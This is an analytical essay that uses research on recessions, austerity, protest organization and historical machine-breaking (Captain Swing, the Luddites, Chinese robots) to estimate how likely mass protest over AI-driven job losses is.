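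Yearly national averages hide some of the shocks most likely to cause protest. Suppose employers in a region with 300,000 workers dismiss 60,000 of them within a few months. One in five of the region's workers has lost a job, but in a country with 30 million workers the national unemployment rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points. And if the dismissals come in December and the marches in January, a study that compares events within the same year will miss the connection.

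Studies of local or sudden shocks find clearer effects. Cantoni and colleagues describe research by Campante, Chor and Li (2023) on China, where a slowdown in world trade hit export industries and led to strikes and protests. They also cite a study of 1930s China in which a shortage of bank credit led to protest. Such studies can compare places hit hard by a shock with places it mostly spared under the same national government. They are more useful for predicting where protest will occur than whether it will increase nationwide. Researchers may also choose to study a shock because they already know unrest followed.

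Studies that compare countries can also miss the effect of a shock that hits many of them at once. Ponticelli and Voth, like Cantoni and colleagues, remove changes common to all countries in a given year, so that worldwide events don't distort the comparison. AI could cause such an event. If it raised unemployment and protest equally in all countries in 2028, these methods would find no effect.

Different kinds of hardship can also have opposite effects on protest. *Economic grievances and political protest* (Kurer, Häusermann and colleagues, 2019) combined surveys from 2006 to 2012 with data on protest in 28 European countries. People who were already badly off were less likely to protest, while those whose prospects were getting worse were more likely to. A study that groups both together as "economic hardship" could find almost no effect because the two cancel out. This supports relative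 deprivation theory more than most of the national studies do, since people mobilized when their position worsened.

As AI reduces demand for someone's work, she may be ready to protest at first but less able to later. A paralegal who sees her prospects shrinking may be ready to march, but after two years without work she may have lost the money, contacts and confidence that protest requires. Kurer and colleagues also found that being badly off no longer kept people away from politics where protest was already widespread. Long-term unemployment may therefore do little to start a movement but still add people to one that already exists.

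Some researchers think perceptions matter more than official statistics. Vassallo (2016) found that objective economic conditions did little to explain protest in Europe, while people's views of their own economic well-being explained more. Galais and Lorenzini (2017), writing about demonstrations in Spain, argue that austerity caused financial and work-related grievances that went well beyond unemployment. A worker who keeps her job but takes a pay cut, for example, would not show up in the unemployment rate.

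Yagci points out, however, that people who dislike a government for other reasons may tell a survey interviewer that the economy is doing badly. Protesters may also mention hardship to justify what they have already done. Complaints about AI in a survey of protesters would be open to the same objection. They would be more convincing if they came before the protest and were most common in the occupations that had lost work.

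### Blame and the size of the loss

Differences in whom people blame for a loss could reconcile these findings. If blame matters more than the amount people lose, a small loss from a budget cut, which has an obvious culprit, should produce more protest than a large loss from a recession, which may seem to be nobody's fault.

*Macro Shocks, Regulatory Quality and Costly Political Action* (Dorsch, Dunz and Maarek, 2012) models how a shock could lead people to blame a ruler. In the model, citizens of an autocracy can see how well they are living, but not whether the ruler is running the economy for the benefit of friends. A slump makes them suspicious if slumps are more common under corrupt rulers than under honest ones.

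As an invented example, suppose citizens initially see a 50% chance that their ruler is honest, and severe slumps occur in 5% of years under honest rulers and 20% under corrupt ones. After a slump, their estimate falls to 5 ÷ (5 + 20), or 20%. If slumps were equally common under both, the estimate would stay at 50%, however painful the slump. In this model, people revolt when they think a replacement would probably be better, so the same loss can lead to revolt in one country and not in another.

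To test the idea, Dorsch and colleagues compared autocracies and emerging democracies between 1970 and 2007. Economic shocks made protest more likely where business regulation was poor but had no clear effect where it was good. They took poor regulation as a sign that rulers were protecting well-connected firms. This could explain why studies that average over all autocracies find so little. The evidence is only moderately strong. Dorsch and colleagues used changes in the weather to isolate shocks that protest had not caused, but in many versions of the test the weather predicted growth poorly. Badly regulated countries may also do less to help people through a slump, so losses there may be larger as well as easier to blame on someone.

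In the European crisis, too, the economic protest that Kriesi and colleagues recorded was aimed at how governments managed the crisis and not at private companies, even though banks were a central cause of it. *Contention in times of crisis* argues that earlier research overstated anti-austerity feeling and gave too little weight to political grievances.

*The return of the economy* (Gessler and Schulte-Cloos, 2020) reports that governments also blamed international institutions for austerity packages, while right-wing challengers turned economic fears into demands to reserve welfare benefits for a narrower group. Kriesi and Wang found that when the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, had intervened, hardship did less to turn southern Europeans against their political systems. The IMF may have taken some of the blame, but its loans may also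 have made the crisis less severe.

In 2014 and 2015, Ireland's economy was recovering and was the fastest-growing in Europe, yet tens of thousands of people demonstrated against a new water charge. The charge was small compared with what many households had lost in the crash, but a particular government had imposed it and could withdraw it.

The strongest evidence against a simple blame theory is Ponticelli and Voth's finding that spending cuts led to unrest but tax rises did not. Governments decide on both, and people can easily find out who is responsible, so if blame were enough, both should lead to unrest. Organization theories suggest that spending cuts may be dangerous to governments partly because they affect people who are able to resist. A tax rise is often spread over millions of people who do not know one another, while a spending cut may fall on teachers, railway workers or pensioners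 who already have unions or associations. In France in 1995, civil servants and public utility workers organized the strikes against the Juppé plan.

The size of the loss still matters when the source of blame is the same. Larger spending cuts led to more unrest, and countries with deeper downturns had more Occupy protests. Chinese workers in export industries protested after foreign demand fell, even though no decision by their government had caused the fall. Blame helps explain which losses lead to protest, but these studies do not show that it matters more than size. Most of them also infer blame from the kind of loss, the target of a protest or general dissatisfaction with politics, rather than measuring directly whom people held responsible for their losses.

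### Losses caused by firms

Most layoffs due to AI will come from decisions by private employers, which makes them harder to organize against than a national budget cut. There may be no single announcement, because thousands of firms will act at different times and some will just stop hiring. Workers may blame their manager, the company that built the software, foreign competitors, the government or themselves. An employer that reinstates its staff may lose business to rivals that use AI, so protesters have less reason to think pressure on one firm will work.

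For these reasons, a forecaster should expect less mass protest from a given number of AI layoffs than from an equally large loss imposed by a government. But part of the apparent difference comes from how protests were counted. Ponticelli and Voth included demonstrations only if they opposed the government, and general strikes only if they were aimed at national policy. If dismissed clerks marched peacefully on an insurer's headquarters, the march would not appear in their figures. Kriesi and colleagues provide better evidence, because they found that protesters did not target private corporations even though their definition of protest did not require a government target. However, they studied a crisis in which governments had made very visible decisions, and people may respond differently when the decisions come mainly from companies.

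The Chinese export slowdown is in some ways a closer parallel, since the losses came through private markets and fell on particular places. Cantoni and colleagues report that the central government then replaced local leaders in areas with more unrest than the slowdown could explain. It apparently expected some protest from the economic shock alone and held officials responsible for the rest. The case shows that losses from a market shock can lead to local protests. It is much weaker evidence about whether those protests will join into a national movement, particularly in a democracy. Protests against labour-saving machines are an even closer parallel and need separate treatment.

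Loss of prospects can matter as well as loss of income. Cantoni and colleagues cite research by Bai and Jia (2016) on China's abolition of the imperial civil service examination in 1905. Educated people had expected to advance through the examination, and its abolition led to widespread protests and uprisings. Students whose intended professions disappear because of AI would be in a similar position, although those professions may shrink gradually as firms hire fewer beginners, rather than end by government decree.

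Several kinds of government action could turn losses caused by firms into a dispute with the state:

- a government replaces its own employees with AI, which makes it the employer as well;
- it subsidizes companies that are cutting staff, or blocks a law that would limit dismissals;
- it refuses or reduces help for people who have lost work;
- lower tax revenue from wages leads it to cut public services.

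A forecaster should watch for these decisions and expect any increase in protest to come soon after the announcement. The date of the layoffs may be a poor guide. It also matters whether a country is doing worse than its neighbours. If AI displaces workers at the same rate everywhere, people have little reason to blame their own government. They have much more reason to do so if displaced workers receive two years' pay in a neighbouring country and nothing in their own.

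An economic contraction of eight to ten percentage points, without large budget cuts, is associated with roughly 20 to 50% more protest in Ponticelli and Voth's European data and in Yagci's count of Occupy protests. Spending cuts above 3% of GDP are associated with about two to three times as many incidents, though those are raw averages. As a rough adjustment, a severe downturn alone would raise the 1.5% starting probability for the example question about American protests over AI to about 2%, and a downturn with large cuts would raise it to between 3 and 4.5%.

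Both adjustments assume that large, lasting movements increase in proportion to ordinary incidents, which none of these studies tested. The higher figure needs particular care because cuts to schools or pensions would probably cause protests about those cuts, which would not count toward the example question. Denying support to workers displaced by AI would be much more likely to produce protests that count.

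## Judge organization and political openings

Economic shocks of similar size have led to mass protest in some countries and very little in others. According to organization theories, the difference comes from people's capacity to act. If that is right, a forecaster could learn more from the state of unions, networks and elections than from the size of the loss.

### Hardship without revolt

David Snyder and Charles Tilly tested the two explanations against each other in *Hardship and Collective Violence in France, 1830 to 1960* (1972). They compared the amount of violent protest in France each year with prices and industrial output. They found no tendency for violence to increase when food became expensive or factories slowed down, as it should have if hardship drove people to revolt. Signs of a struggle over national power, such as elections and government repression, explained the violence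 somewhat better.

The result counts against any large, direct effect of hardship, but the study used yearly national figures, which can hide severe local hardship. It also covered only violent events, so it excluded peaceful protests. Violence often begins when police break up a crowd, so the link with repression may partly reflect how governments respond to protest rather than why people protest.

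Marienthal, an industrial village 25 kilometers south of Vienna, lost its only factory in 1930. The closure left 1,200 workers unemployed and almost three-quarters of the population dependent on government support. According to the historian Marcus in *Austria*, Otto Bauer, the leader of the Austrian Social Democrats, suggested studying the village to settle an argument over whether long unemployment made workers apathetic or revolutionary.

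A group of young researchers arrived in late 1931 and, according to *An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932), spent three months collecting all the material they could find on how people lived. They then sorted families by how well they were coping. The psychologist Oscar Oeser reports that 23% were unbroken, even if in despair, 69% were resigned, and 8% were broken, meaning they had stopped looking after their children or keeping up appearances. Of 100 men, 88 no longer carried a watch. People read few newspapers and made hardly any plans.

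The study became a classic book, *Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel. Its main thesis was that long unemployment makes people so apathetic that they stop using even the few opportunities they still have. In this account, people expect less as their opportunities shrink, and their lower expectations lead them to miss some of the opportunities that remain.

Both families of theory can explain this. According to organization theories, the villagers had lost the daily contact and money that collective action requires. Relative deprivation had probably shrunk too, because people can lower their idea of what they think they deserve. Gurr's theory would therefore also predict resignation, but only after people had adjusted to the loss.

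Past efforts to organize the unemployed offer one way to separate the explanations. In the United States in the early 1930s, left-wing groups recruited unemployed people, stopped evictions and won higher relief payments. But their core membership was perhaps 100,000 in 1933, less than 1% of the unemployed. Organization helped some people act, but it did not produce a mass movement of the unemployed even at the worst point of the Depression.

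The Marienthal study covered only one village, and the researchers arrived at least a year after the factory closed, so they could have missed anger in the first few months. They also classified families by how they coped at home, and a resigned family might still have joined a march if someone had organized one. The study is better evidence that readiness to protest fades than that it never existed.

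### A direct contest between theories

*Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?* (Chenoweth and Ulfelder, 2017) is the most direct comparison of the theories as forecasting tools. Chenoweth and Ulfelder built four models, one each from grievance, resource mobilization, political opportunity and modernization theories. Modernization theory explains uprisings by the social changes that accompany economic development. Each model was a short list of country conditions, and they tested how well it predicted where and when major nonviolent uprisings would start.

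They scored the models out of sample, on cases not used to build them. A model with enough variables can fit almost any history, including its coincidences, so only new cases show whether its patterns hold generally.

One of the two scores was AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks the cases. A model that gave every country ten times the correct risk could still have a perfect AUC. The other, the logarithmic score, also depends on the probabilities themselves. The lower the probability a forecast gave to what happened, the larger its penalty. If an uprising occurs, the penalty is 3.9 points for a forecast of 2% and 1.6 for a forecast of 20%. If no uprising occurs, the penalties are 0.02 and 0.22.

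The political opportunity model did best, both on the cases used to build it and on new ones. The grievance and resource mobilization models also had some explanatory power. This result is useful support for political opportunity theory, since Meyer had found few studies that tested it against rival theories. The grievance model's partial success counts against McCarthy and Zald's assumption that every society has enough discontent to support a movement.

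Chenoweth and Ulfelder then combined the strongest variables from all four models to forecast the uprisings of 2011 and 2012, with mixed results. They concluded that explanations of these uprisings should focus more on people's choices and less on the conditions around them. That may be right, but two years is a short test period, and uprisings spread quickly between countries during the Arab Spring in 2011. Later forecasting models have a longer record.

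The contest was also about a different kind of event from a movement over lost jobs. Major nonviolent uprisings usually aim to change who governs a country. *Words and deeds*, by Cunningham, Gleditsch and colleagues, uses Chenoweth and Ulfelder's data to count 18 countries with large nonviolent campaigns in 2013, about one in eleven. Demonstrators who want severance pay or limits on AI can get what they want without removing a government. Political openings probably matter to them too, but the contest's finding that openings matter more than grievances may not hold for their movements.

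### From a demand to a mass campaign

Cunningham and colleagues divide mobilization into two stages, whereas most studies look only at the final outcome, such as whether a country had a civil war or a mass campaign. In the first stage, an organization publicly demands a fundamental change, such as a new government or a rerun of an election. In the second, large numbers of people either take up the demand or do not. The researchers followed 101 countries, none of them an established democracy, from 1960 to 2012.

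In most cases, demands for changes in government led to no large-scale action. Opposition parties in Kazakhstan made such demands almost constantly after independence in 1991 without ever starting a mass campaign. Reformers in Ukraine made them for more than a decade before the Orange Revolution of 2004, when allegations of electoral fraud brought huge crowds onto the streets of Kyiv. Organized groups in both countries had a grievance and expressed it openly for years, so a forecaster could not have predicted from those facts that 2004 would be different in Ukraine, but could have predicted it from the disputed election.

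The same condition can also affect each stage differently. Cunningham and colleagues expected organizations in richer countries to make fewer demands of this kind, because people are better off and governments can monitor them more closely. But once an organization has made a demand, they expected a mass campaign to be more likely in a richer country, where the state depends on the cooperation of taxpayers and workers. A study that looked only at the final outcome might find that wealth made no difference.

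The results for political systems only partly fit Tilly's curve. Organizations were more likely to make these demands in partly democratic countries than in democracies, and mass nonviolent campaigns were then more likely to follow, as the curve implies. But campaigns were also more likely to follow in full autocracies, where repression should have discouraged them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that people feel safer joining in when they see others openly challenge a harsh government. A lack of open dissent in such countries may therefore be a poor sign of stability.

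The first stage of a movement over AI might be a union or professional association demanding a halt to dismissals. Many organizations will make such demands, and most will probably never bring 100,000 people onto the streets, so a demand should raise a forecast only slightly. If nobody has made one, the forecast should fall by more than a demand would have raised it, although some movements form so quickly that the demand and the crowd appear together.

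### Phones and downturns in Africa

Grievance and organization may also have little effect without each other, because people may need both a reason to protest and a way to coordinate. *Liberation Technology* (Manacorda and Tesei, 2020) tested this with data on mobile phone coverage and protest across Africa between 1998 and 2012.

Manacorda and Tesei compared small areas within the same country, some of which got a phone signal years before others. Phone companies tend to build first in cities, where protests are common anyway. To account for this, they used differences in how often lightning strikes. Storms damage phone equipment, so areas with frequent lightning got coverage more slowly, for reasons that had little to do with politics. Before mobile phones arrived, these areas had no more or less protest than others, which suggests that lightning affected protest only through the phones.

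Mobile phone coverage increased protest only when the economy was doing badly. When growth fell by about four percentage points, protests per person rose by 8 to 23% more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none, depending on the source of the protest data. According to Microeconomic Insights' *Liberation Technology*, a summary of the study, the effect was larger in cities, in undemocratic countries and where the state controlled the traditional media.

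Phone coverage might also help journalists hear about protests, which would make protests seem more common in connected areas than they were. Manacorda and Tesei checked for this with surveys that asked people whether they had protested, and the results were very similar.

The study is some of the best evidence that explaining protest takes both organization and grievance theories, because its results match neither theory alone. Pure organization theory predicts that better communication will lead to more protest whatever the state of the economy, because grievances are always common. Pure grievance theory predicts that a downturn will have the same effect on protest with or without phones.

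However, Manacorda and Tesei estimate that about half of the effect of phones came from coordination, as people learned that others would take part, and the other half from information. Only the coordination half is clearly evidence for organization theories, because information may add to a grievance, as when a caller describes layoffs in the next town or explains that a minister caused them.

The figure of 8 to 23% cannot be applied directly to AI, because almost everyone in the countries where AI is spreading fastest already has a phone, and the study largely predates mobile internet and social media. The study still suggests that organization and economic hardship should be assessed together. A well-organized union may add almost nothing to the chance of protest over AI while its members are doing well, but it could add a great deal after they lose work.

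### Why some movements last

A protest that starts easily may not last. Cantoni and colleagues found that the number of cities with protests fell by 40% on average within a week of a movement's peak. The drop was larger in autocracies and weak democracies than in mature democracies, probably because of repression. A substantial number of movements persisted, with protests in a fifth as many cities a month after the peak as at the peak.

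Suppose a movement's crowds peak in the first week and then shrink at the same rate, 40% a week. The movement would need about 460,000 people at the start to have 100,000 left in the fourth week. A first march of 150,000 would shrink to 90,000 by the second week. Real crowds can recover, and a movement may take several weeks to reach its peak, but the calculation shows why one very large march is weak evidence of a sustained movement.

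Cantoni and colleagues note that researchers know much less about why protests end than about how they start. However, two studies have measured how one protest affects the next.

The first concerns the Tea Party, an American conservative movement that opposed the government's response to the 2008 crisis. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended its first nationwide rallies on 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing tax returns. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) tested whether these rallies made the movement stronger. It compared counties where it rained that day with counties that had been equally likely to get rain but stayed dry. Comparing counties by rally size could have been misleading, because a large rally might only reflect how conservative a county already was.

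In a county of 100,000 people, rain on the day of the 2009 rally kept about 82 people away, roughly half of those who would have come, and reduced attendance at the 2010 rally by about 65. Each additional protester in 2009 therefore led to about 0.8 more in 2010, though the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 0.25 to 1.3. Counties that stayed dry in 2009 also had about 13% more local organizers than rainy ones and gave more money to a Tea Party fund.

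Average attendance fell by more than half, from 0.16% of the population in 2009 to 0.07% in 2010, so it would be wrong to conclude that four in five protesters came back. The first rally influenced where the movement was strong, but crowds were shrinking nationwide. Rain also reduced newspaper coverage of the rallies, so some of the later difference may have come from publicity rather than from taking part.

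Many of the local organizers first met at rallies, so organization was partly a result of protest as well as a cause of it. The groups they formed then put much of their effort into raising money, building local chapters and winning elections, and the movement lasted but shifted away from street protest. In a forecast that counts only demonstrations, strong organization can eventually lower the probability of sustained mobilization.

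The second study, *Persistent Political Engagement* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2021), shows more directly how taking part once can lead people to take part again. Hong Kong had a march for political rights every 1 July. Before the 2017 march, Bursztyn and colleagues offered HK$350 to randomly chosen students from a sample of 849 at one university to help estimate the size of the crowd, a task they could do only by going. The offer raised attendance by about ten percentage points, from a base of about 1%. In 2018, with no money on offer, the students who had received the 2017 offer were still about five points more likely to march than the others. Among students who marched in 2017 because of the offer, doing so raised the chance of marching in 2018 by about 47 percentage points.

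The researchers also varied how many students in each group received the offer. A group was usually made up of people who studied the same subject in the same year. In 2017 this made no difference, and the offer worked equally well on students who were almost alone in getting it. By 2018 it made all the difference:

| Share of the group that received the offer | Effect on attendance in 2017 | Effect on attendance in 2018 |
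|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody else | About 13 points, but very imprecise | About 3 points lower |
| Half | About 10 points | About 3 points higher |
| Three-quarters | About 10 points | About 8 points higher |

Students who received the offer along with many of their classmates made more friends who were politically active. They were also much more likely to follow through on a plan to march. Bursztyn and colleagues found no convincing evidence that these students' political views had changed, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule it out. Whether students kept protesting seems to have depended more on whom they knew than on how strongly they objected to the government.

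Only about 380 students received the offer, so a five-point difference is roughly 19 people. The marches were also legal, peaceful and a year apart, while a sustained movement might require people to turn out every week and risk arrest. Turnout had ranged from under 20,000 to over 500,000 in different years. Social ties do not change that much from one summer to the next, so events and political conditions must have caused most of the variation.

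Still, the experiment suggests that people who attend a first protest over AI are more likely to return if most of their coworkers attended too. For example, 30 dismissed clerks from one office of 40 would be more likely to attend the next march than 30 from 30 different offices. A count of participants would not show this difference.

### Fast protests and weak organizations

Online tools may have made the size of a first protest a worse guide to what follows. In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues that movements can now grow very quickly without first building the organization they will need later. She compares this to climbing Mount Everest, as Schneier (2017) recounts in *Book Review*. Sherpas carry supplies and lay ropes, so people with limited training can reach heights where they cannot cope if something goes wrong. Facebook and Twitter similarly let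 the Egyptian protests of 2011 come together within days.

In the past, organizers might have needed months of meetings to bring 100,000 people to a square. The Laboratorium (2017), a blog, explains that in Tufekci's view this work left them with friendships, shared experience and ways of making decisions, which she calls "network internalities". Online movements are good at recruiting people and finding supplies, and can even run field hospitals. But they struggle to agree on who should speak at an assembly, and struggle even more to agree on a change of strategy. They tend to repeat the tactic that first brought them together, a problem Tufekci calls "tactical freeze".

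If she is right, forecasters should ask how long a protest took to organize as well as how many people came. A march that a coalition prepared for six months is better evidence of lasting capacity than an equally large one organized online in a week.

Tufekci's argument relies mainly on close study of particular movements, and the broader data are mixed. *Only a moment in time* (Dahl et al., 2026) cites research by Chenoweth which found that the success rate of nonviolent mobilization fell from over 65% in the 1990s to 34% after 2010. That fits her account, but governments may also have become better at resisting protest. The success rate also doesn't measure persistence, since a movement that wins quickly has no reason to continue. Cantoni and colleagues found that durable and recurring movements became more important after the Arab Spring, just as social media was spreading. That is hard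 to reconcile with the idea that online movements usually collapse, though Tufekci is mainly concerned with what they can achieve.

### The yellow vests

The French yellow vests are difficult to explain with theories that emphasize organization. In autumn 2018, drivers angry about a planned fuel tax increase used Facebook to call for road blockades on Saturday, 17 November. They wore the high-visibility vests that French law requires drivers to keep in their cars. No union or party organized the protest, and the main union leaders kept their distance at first.

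The French interior ministry counted more than 280,000 people on the first Saturday of protests, 166,000 on the second and 136,000 on each of the next two. These four weeks would just meet the size and duration requirements of the American example question, though France has only a fifth as many people as the United States. Turnout fell by about 40% after the first week, as Cantoni and colleagues' data would suggest, but then leveled off. Smaller protests continued every Saturday into the summer of 2019.

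A forecaster who relied on resource mobilization theory would probably have missed the yellow vest protests, because the protesters had little money, no established leaders and no powerful allies. Political opportunity theory would not have helped much either, because President Macron had a large majority in parliament and the next presidential election was more than three years away. A simple grievance theory also does not easily explain the timing, since the economy was growing and unemployment was falling. The clearest warning sign was a government decision that people could see and oppose. Such decisions also preceded many protests against budget cuts.

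Defenders of organization theories reply that the yellow vests were organized, but in an unfamiliar way. People used local Facebook groups to arrange when and where to meet. They occupied roundabouts, where they built huts, cooked together and talked to neighbors they had never met. Tilly's definition of organization requires a shared identity and actual ties between people. Anyone could adopt the shared identity by wearing a yellow vest, and protesters formed ties at the roundabouts. As in Hong Kong, people who had protested together then had friends to join at later protests.

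This reply is more persuasive about why the movement lasted than about why it started. Most of the ties at the roundabouts formed after the protest had begun, so they cannot have caused it. The Facebook groups did exist beforehand, but if any group of people who talk to one another counts as organization, then every protest is organized and the theory cannot be proved wrong. Forecasters can use the theory only if they define in advance which groups count and how large or active they must be.

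The yellow vests also fit only part of Tufekci's argument. They did have trouble making decisions. They repeated the same Saturday protests for months, and when some of them named a group of spokespeople, others refused to accept it. In the European elections of May 2019, candidates who ran in the movement's name won less than 1% of the vote. But none of this ended the protests quickly, and the lack of leaders may even have prolonged them. When the French government dropped the tax rise in early December and Macron promised about €10 billion in other help, nobody had the authority to accept for the yellow vests and call off the protests, as a union can call off a strike once it has a deal.

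The concessions still seem to have reduced turnout, which fell by half to 66,000 on the following Saturday, 15 December. This suggests that many people had protested because of the grievance and stopped when the government dealt with part of it. A terrorist attack in Strasbourg that week may also have kept people at home. Turnout then rose to more than 80,000 in January. Governments that respond to job losses from AI with generous support could similarly shrink a movement without ending it.

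A forecaster watching France in October 2018 would have learned little from union membership figures. The Facebook events for 17 November were a better sign because they named places and a date, but many such events draw hardly anyone. After the first Saturday, a more reliable sign would have been whether protesters were still meeting at the roundabouts during the week.

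## Check the precedents in which machines replaced workers

Most people lose in a recession, but a machine that replaces workers usually makes its owner richer. The workers can see who gained from their loss, which may give them someone to blame. Such cases go back more than two centuries, and in a few of them researchers have estimated how much of the unrest the machines caused.

### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

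English farm laborers used to spend much of the winter threshing, or beating harvested grain with a flail to loosen it from the husks. They earned up to half of their winter income this way. With a horse-powered threshing machine, each worker could thresh about five times as much as by hand, and with a water-powered one about ten times as much. The machines spread slowly after 1786, when the first one appeared, and faster after 1810 as they became cheaper and more reliable.

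In August 1830 riots broke out in Kent. Over the following months people in 45 counties burned barns, smashed threshing machines, attacked officials and sent threatening letters, many signed with the name of an invented leader, "Captain Swing". There were about 3,000 incidents.

In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines were a cause of the riots of 1830 to 1832. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to mid-1830 for advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, often because a farm that had one was for sale. They added machines listed in farming surveys and compared 9,674 parishes. Riots took place in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and in 13.6% of the others.

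This comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided machines where they expected trouble, and parishes with machines may have differed in other ways. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with heavy soil otherwise resembled the rest in population density, occupations, spending on the poor and earlier unrest. Those entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as those with none, and less than half as many riots.

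That is strong evidence that the machines caused riots, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Each recorded machine was associated with about 0.4 more riots in the simple comparison and about 6.5 more in the comparison based on soil. The higher figure cannot be right, because multiplying it by the roughly 600 recorded machines gives about 3,900 riots, more than actually took place. The estimate has a wide margin of error, and soil may also have affected unrest in other ways, for example if the failed harvest of 1829 hurt wheat-growing parishes most. The records also omit many machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had appeared in an advertisement.

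A forecaster who predicted a riot in every parish with a recorded machine would have done badly. About 510 parishes had recorded machines, and some 130 of those had riots, for a precision of 26%. Riots took place in nearly 1,400 parishes, so recall would have been about 10%. A complete list of machines would have improved the recall.

The date would have been even harder to predict. Machines had been spreading quickly for twenty years, yet Caprettini and Voth found no link between soil and unrest before 1830, although records for the earlier years are thinner. The riots came after a poor harvest, bad weather and news of revolutions in France and Belgium.

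Each machine had only about a third as much effect on riots in the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing center, where laborers could look for other work, as in the more distant half. The effect was larger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which laborers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Both results come from simple comparisons that don't use soil, so they are weaker evidence than the main finding. But they help explain why such poor people rioted, even though Kurer and colleagues found that badly off Europeans tend to protest less. The laborers' position had recently worsened, and many had no other income and nowhere else to look for work.

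### How the riots spread

Most parishes that rioted had no recorded machine, partly because riots spread from one parish to the next. *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action* (Aidt, Leon and Satchell, 2021) followed 10,335 parishes for 40 weeks. Poverty, land use and the number of machines hardly changed in that time, so comparing each parish with itself over time could show whether riots became more common after one nearby.

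A riot within 10 kilometers raised the number of riots a parish could expect in the following week by more than half. The expected number was tiny to begin with, since at the rate of those weeks the average parish would have had one riot every three and a half years. But each parish had about 34 neighbors within that distance, so the small increases added up. At the height of the wave, one riot led to about 1.7 more in the next week, and unrest grows explosively while that number stays above one. The number dropped sharply after December.

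News of the riots seems to have traveled by word of mouth. Riots increased in the week after a local fair, but mainly if there had been riots near the fair. Parishes close to a stagecoach stop or a town with a newspaper were no more likely than others to riot after their neighbors did. Arrests reduced later rioting in the same parish but had no effect on neighboring parishes.

Riots also spread more readily to parishes that had recently sent petitions to Parliament about slavery, political reform or Catholic rights. Aidt and colleagues take this as a sign that local activists helped organize the unrest. That is reasonable, but these parishes also had more people and more traders and professionals, which could have helped riots spread without activists' help.

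Arson, threatening letters and other acts by a few people spread about twice as strongly as incidents that typically involved ten or more, which matters for forecasting mass mobilization. A laborer could copy a barn fire alone, without anyone having to gather a crowd.

Aidt and Leon-Ablan (2021), in *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest*, estimate that the spread of unrest between parishes more than tripled the direct effect of local conditions. A forecaster who relied only on each parish's hardship, even with exact measurements, would have greatly underestimated the total unrest.

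Local authorities were slow to respond, partly because the volunteers they relied on often sympathized with the rioters. Then a new national government took office in November 1830 and arrested about 2,000 people within a month. Courts passed 252 death sentences, most of which the authorities commuted. According to Aidt and colleagues, the riots also ended because the small parishes ran out of targets and farm work resumed in spring.

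### The Luddites

The Luddites, who broke textile machinery in the English Midlands and North between 1811 and 1816, were better organized than the farm laborers. Many belonged to skilled trades that had long acted together, even though the law banned unions. In Yorkshire the croppers, who finished woolen cloth with heavy shears, had spent years raising money and petitioning Parliament to enforce old laws against the machines that threatened their jobs. Parliament repealed those laws in 1809, and the attacks in Yorkshire began less than three years later.

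Stocking knitters in Nottinghamshire worked on a type of frame that had existed for two centuries. They objected mainly to employers who cut pay and used untrained workers to make cheap stockings, and they broke frames to put pressure on those employers. Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo (2021) note in *More Power to the People* that other researchers have suggested the Luddite riots had a "multitude of causes".

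Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the government sent some 12,000 troops to the affected districts. After trials at York in January 1813, the authorities hanged 17 men. Machine-breaking largely stopped in Yorkshire, though it returned to the Midlands for a time. The Luddites' organization helped them act secretly across a wide area but could not protect them from a government willing to use the army. Democracies today would be much less likely to respond that way, so the quick end of Luddism in Yorkshire is a poor guide to how long a movement over AI would last.

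### Electricity and strikes in Sweden

New technology can also lead the workers it has made more valuable to strike. Molinder and colleagues studied this in Sweden, where the share of parishes connected to the electricity grid rose from under 5% in 1906 to more than 40% in 1916. Electric motors took over threshing and other farm work, while industry, transport and services gained jobs.

Power companies might have built lines first where business was booming, and booms also cause strikes. The researchers therefore focused on 192 parishes along a state-built line between two large hydroelectric plants. These parishes got electricity because they lay between two waterfalls, and strikes had not been rising there beforehand.

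Molinder and colleagues estimate that connecting to the electricity grid increased strikes by about 11%. Strikes for higher pay rose by almost 10%, and strikes against pay cuts or layoffs by about 3%. Strikes increased in industry and services but did not change significantly among farm workers, whose jobs electric motors were replacing. The researchers found only two strikes in the records that might have been attempts to block new technology.

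The difference between the two types of strike is less certain than it looks from these figures. The chance that a parish had at least one strike over higher pay rose by about six percentage points, and the chance that it had at least one against cuts and layoffs rose by nearly four. The second type was much rarer to begin with, so it may have increased just as much in proportion. The local labor force also grew by about 11%, and more workers could mean more strikes even if nobody's bargaining position had changed.

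The contrast between farm and factory is firmer, and it fits theories that emphasize organization. Swedish farm laborers had no lasting national union until 1918, while about half of metalworkers belonged to a union around 1900. The largest stoppage of the period, in 1909, involved more than 300,000 workers. It began when employers locked workers out during a national conflict with the unions, and it had little to do with machines.

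AI could have a similar effect. Electricians who build data centers, for example, may be in high demand and strike for a larger share of the profits. A forecaster who saw strikes increase where AI was spreading might mistake these for protests by displaced workers, but they would not count toward the example question.

### Robots and protest in China

The most direct evidence on protest over modern automation comes from Chinese factories. In *Is an Army of Robots Marching on Chinese Jobs?*, Giuntella and Wang (2019) estimated each place's exposure to robots from its mix of industries in 2000 and the number of robots those industries later installed. Because employers might have bought robots in response to strikes, they predicted Chinese robot use from the spread of robots in the same industries in nine European countries, where Chinese strikes could hardly have affected it. Liu and Zhang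 (2023) also examine whether strikes led employers to buy robots in *Robots and protest*.

Robots reduced employment and pay in Chinese cities. A one-standard-deviation increase in a city's exposure to robots lowered annual wages by 7.7%. Exposure also increased the number of strikes and protests, mainly those over layoffs and wages. The data on unrest came from China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong organization that counted 2,774 incidents in 2015, twice as many as in 2014.

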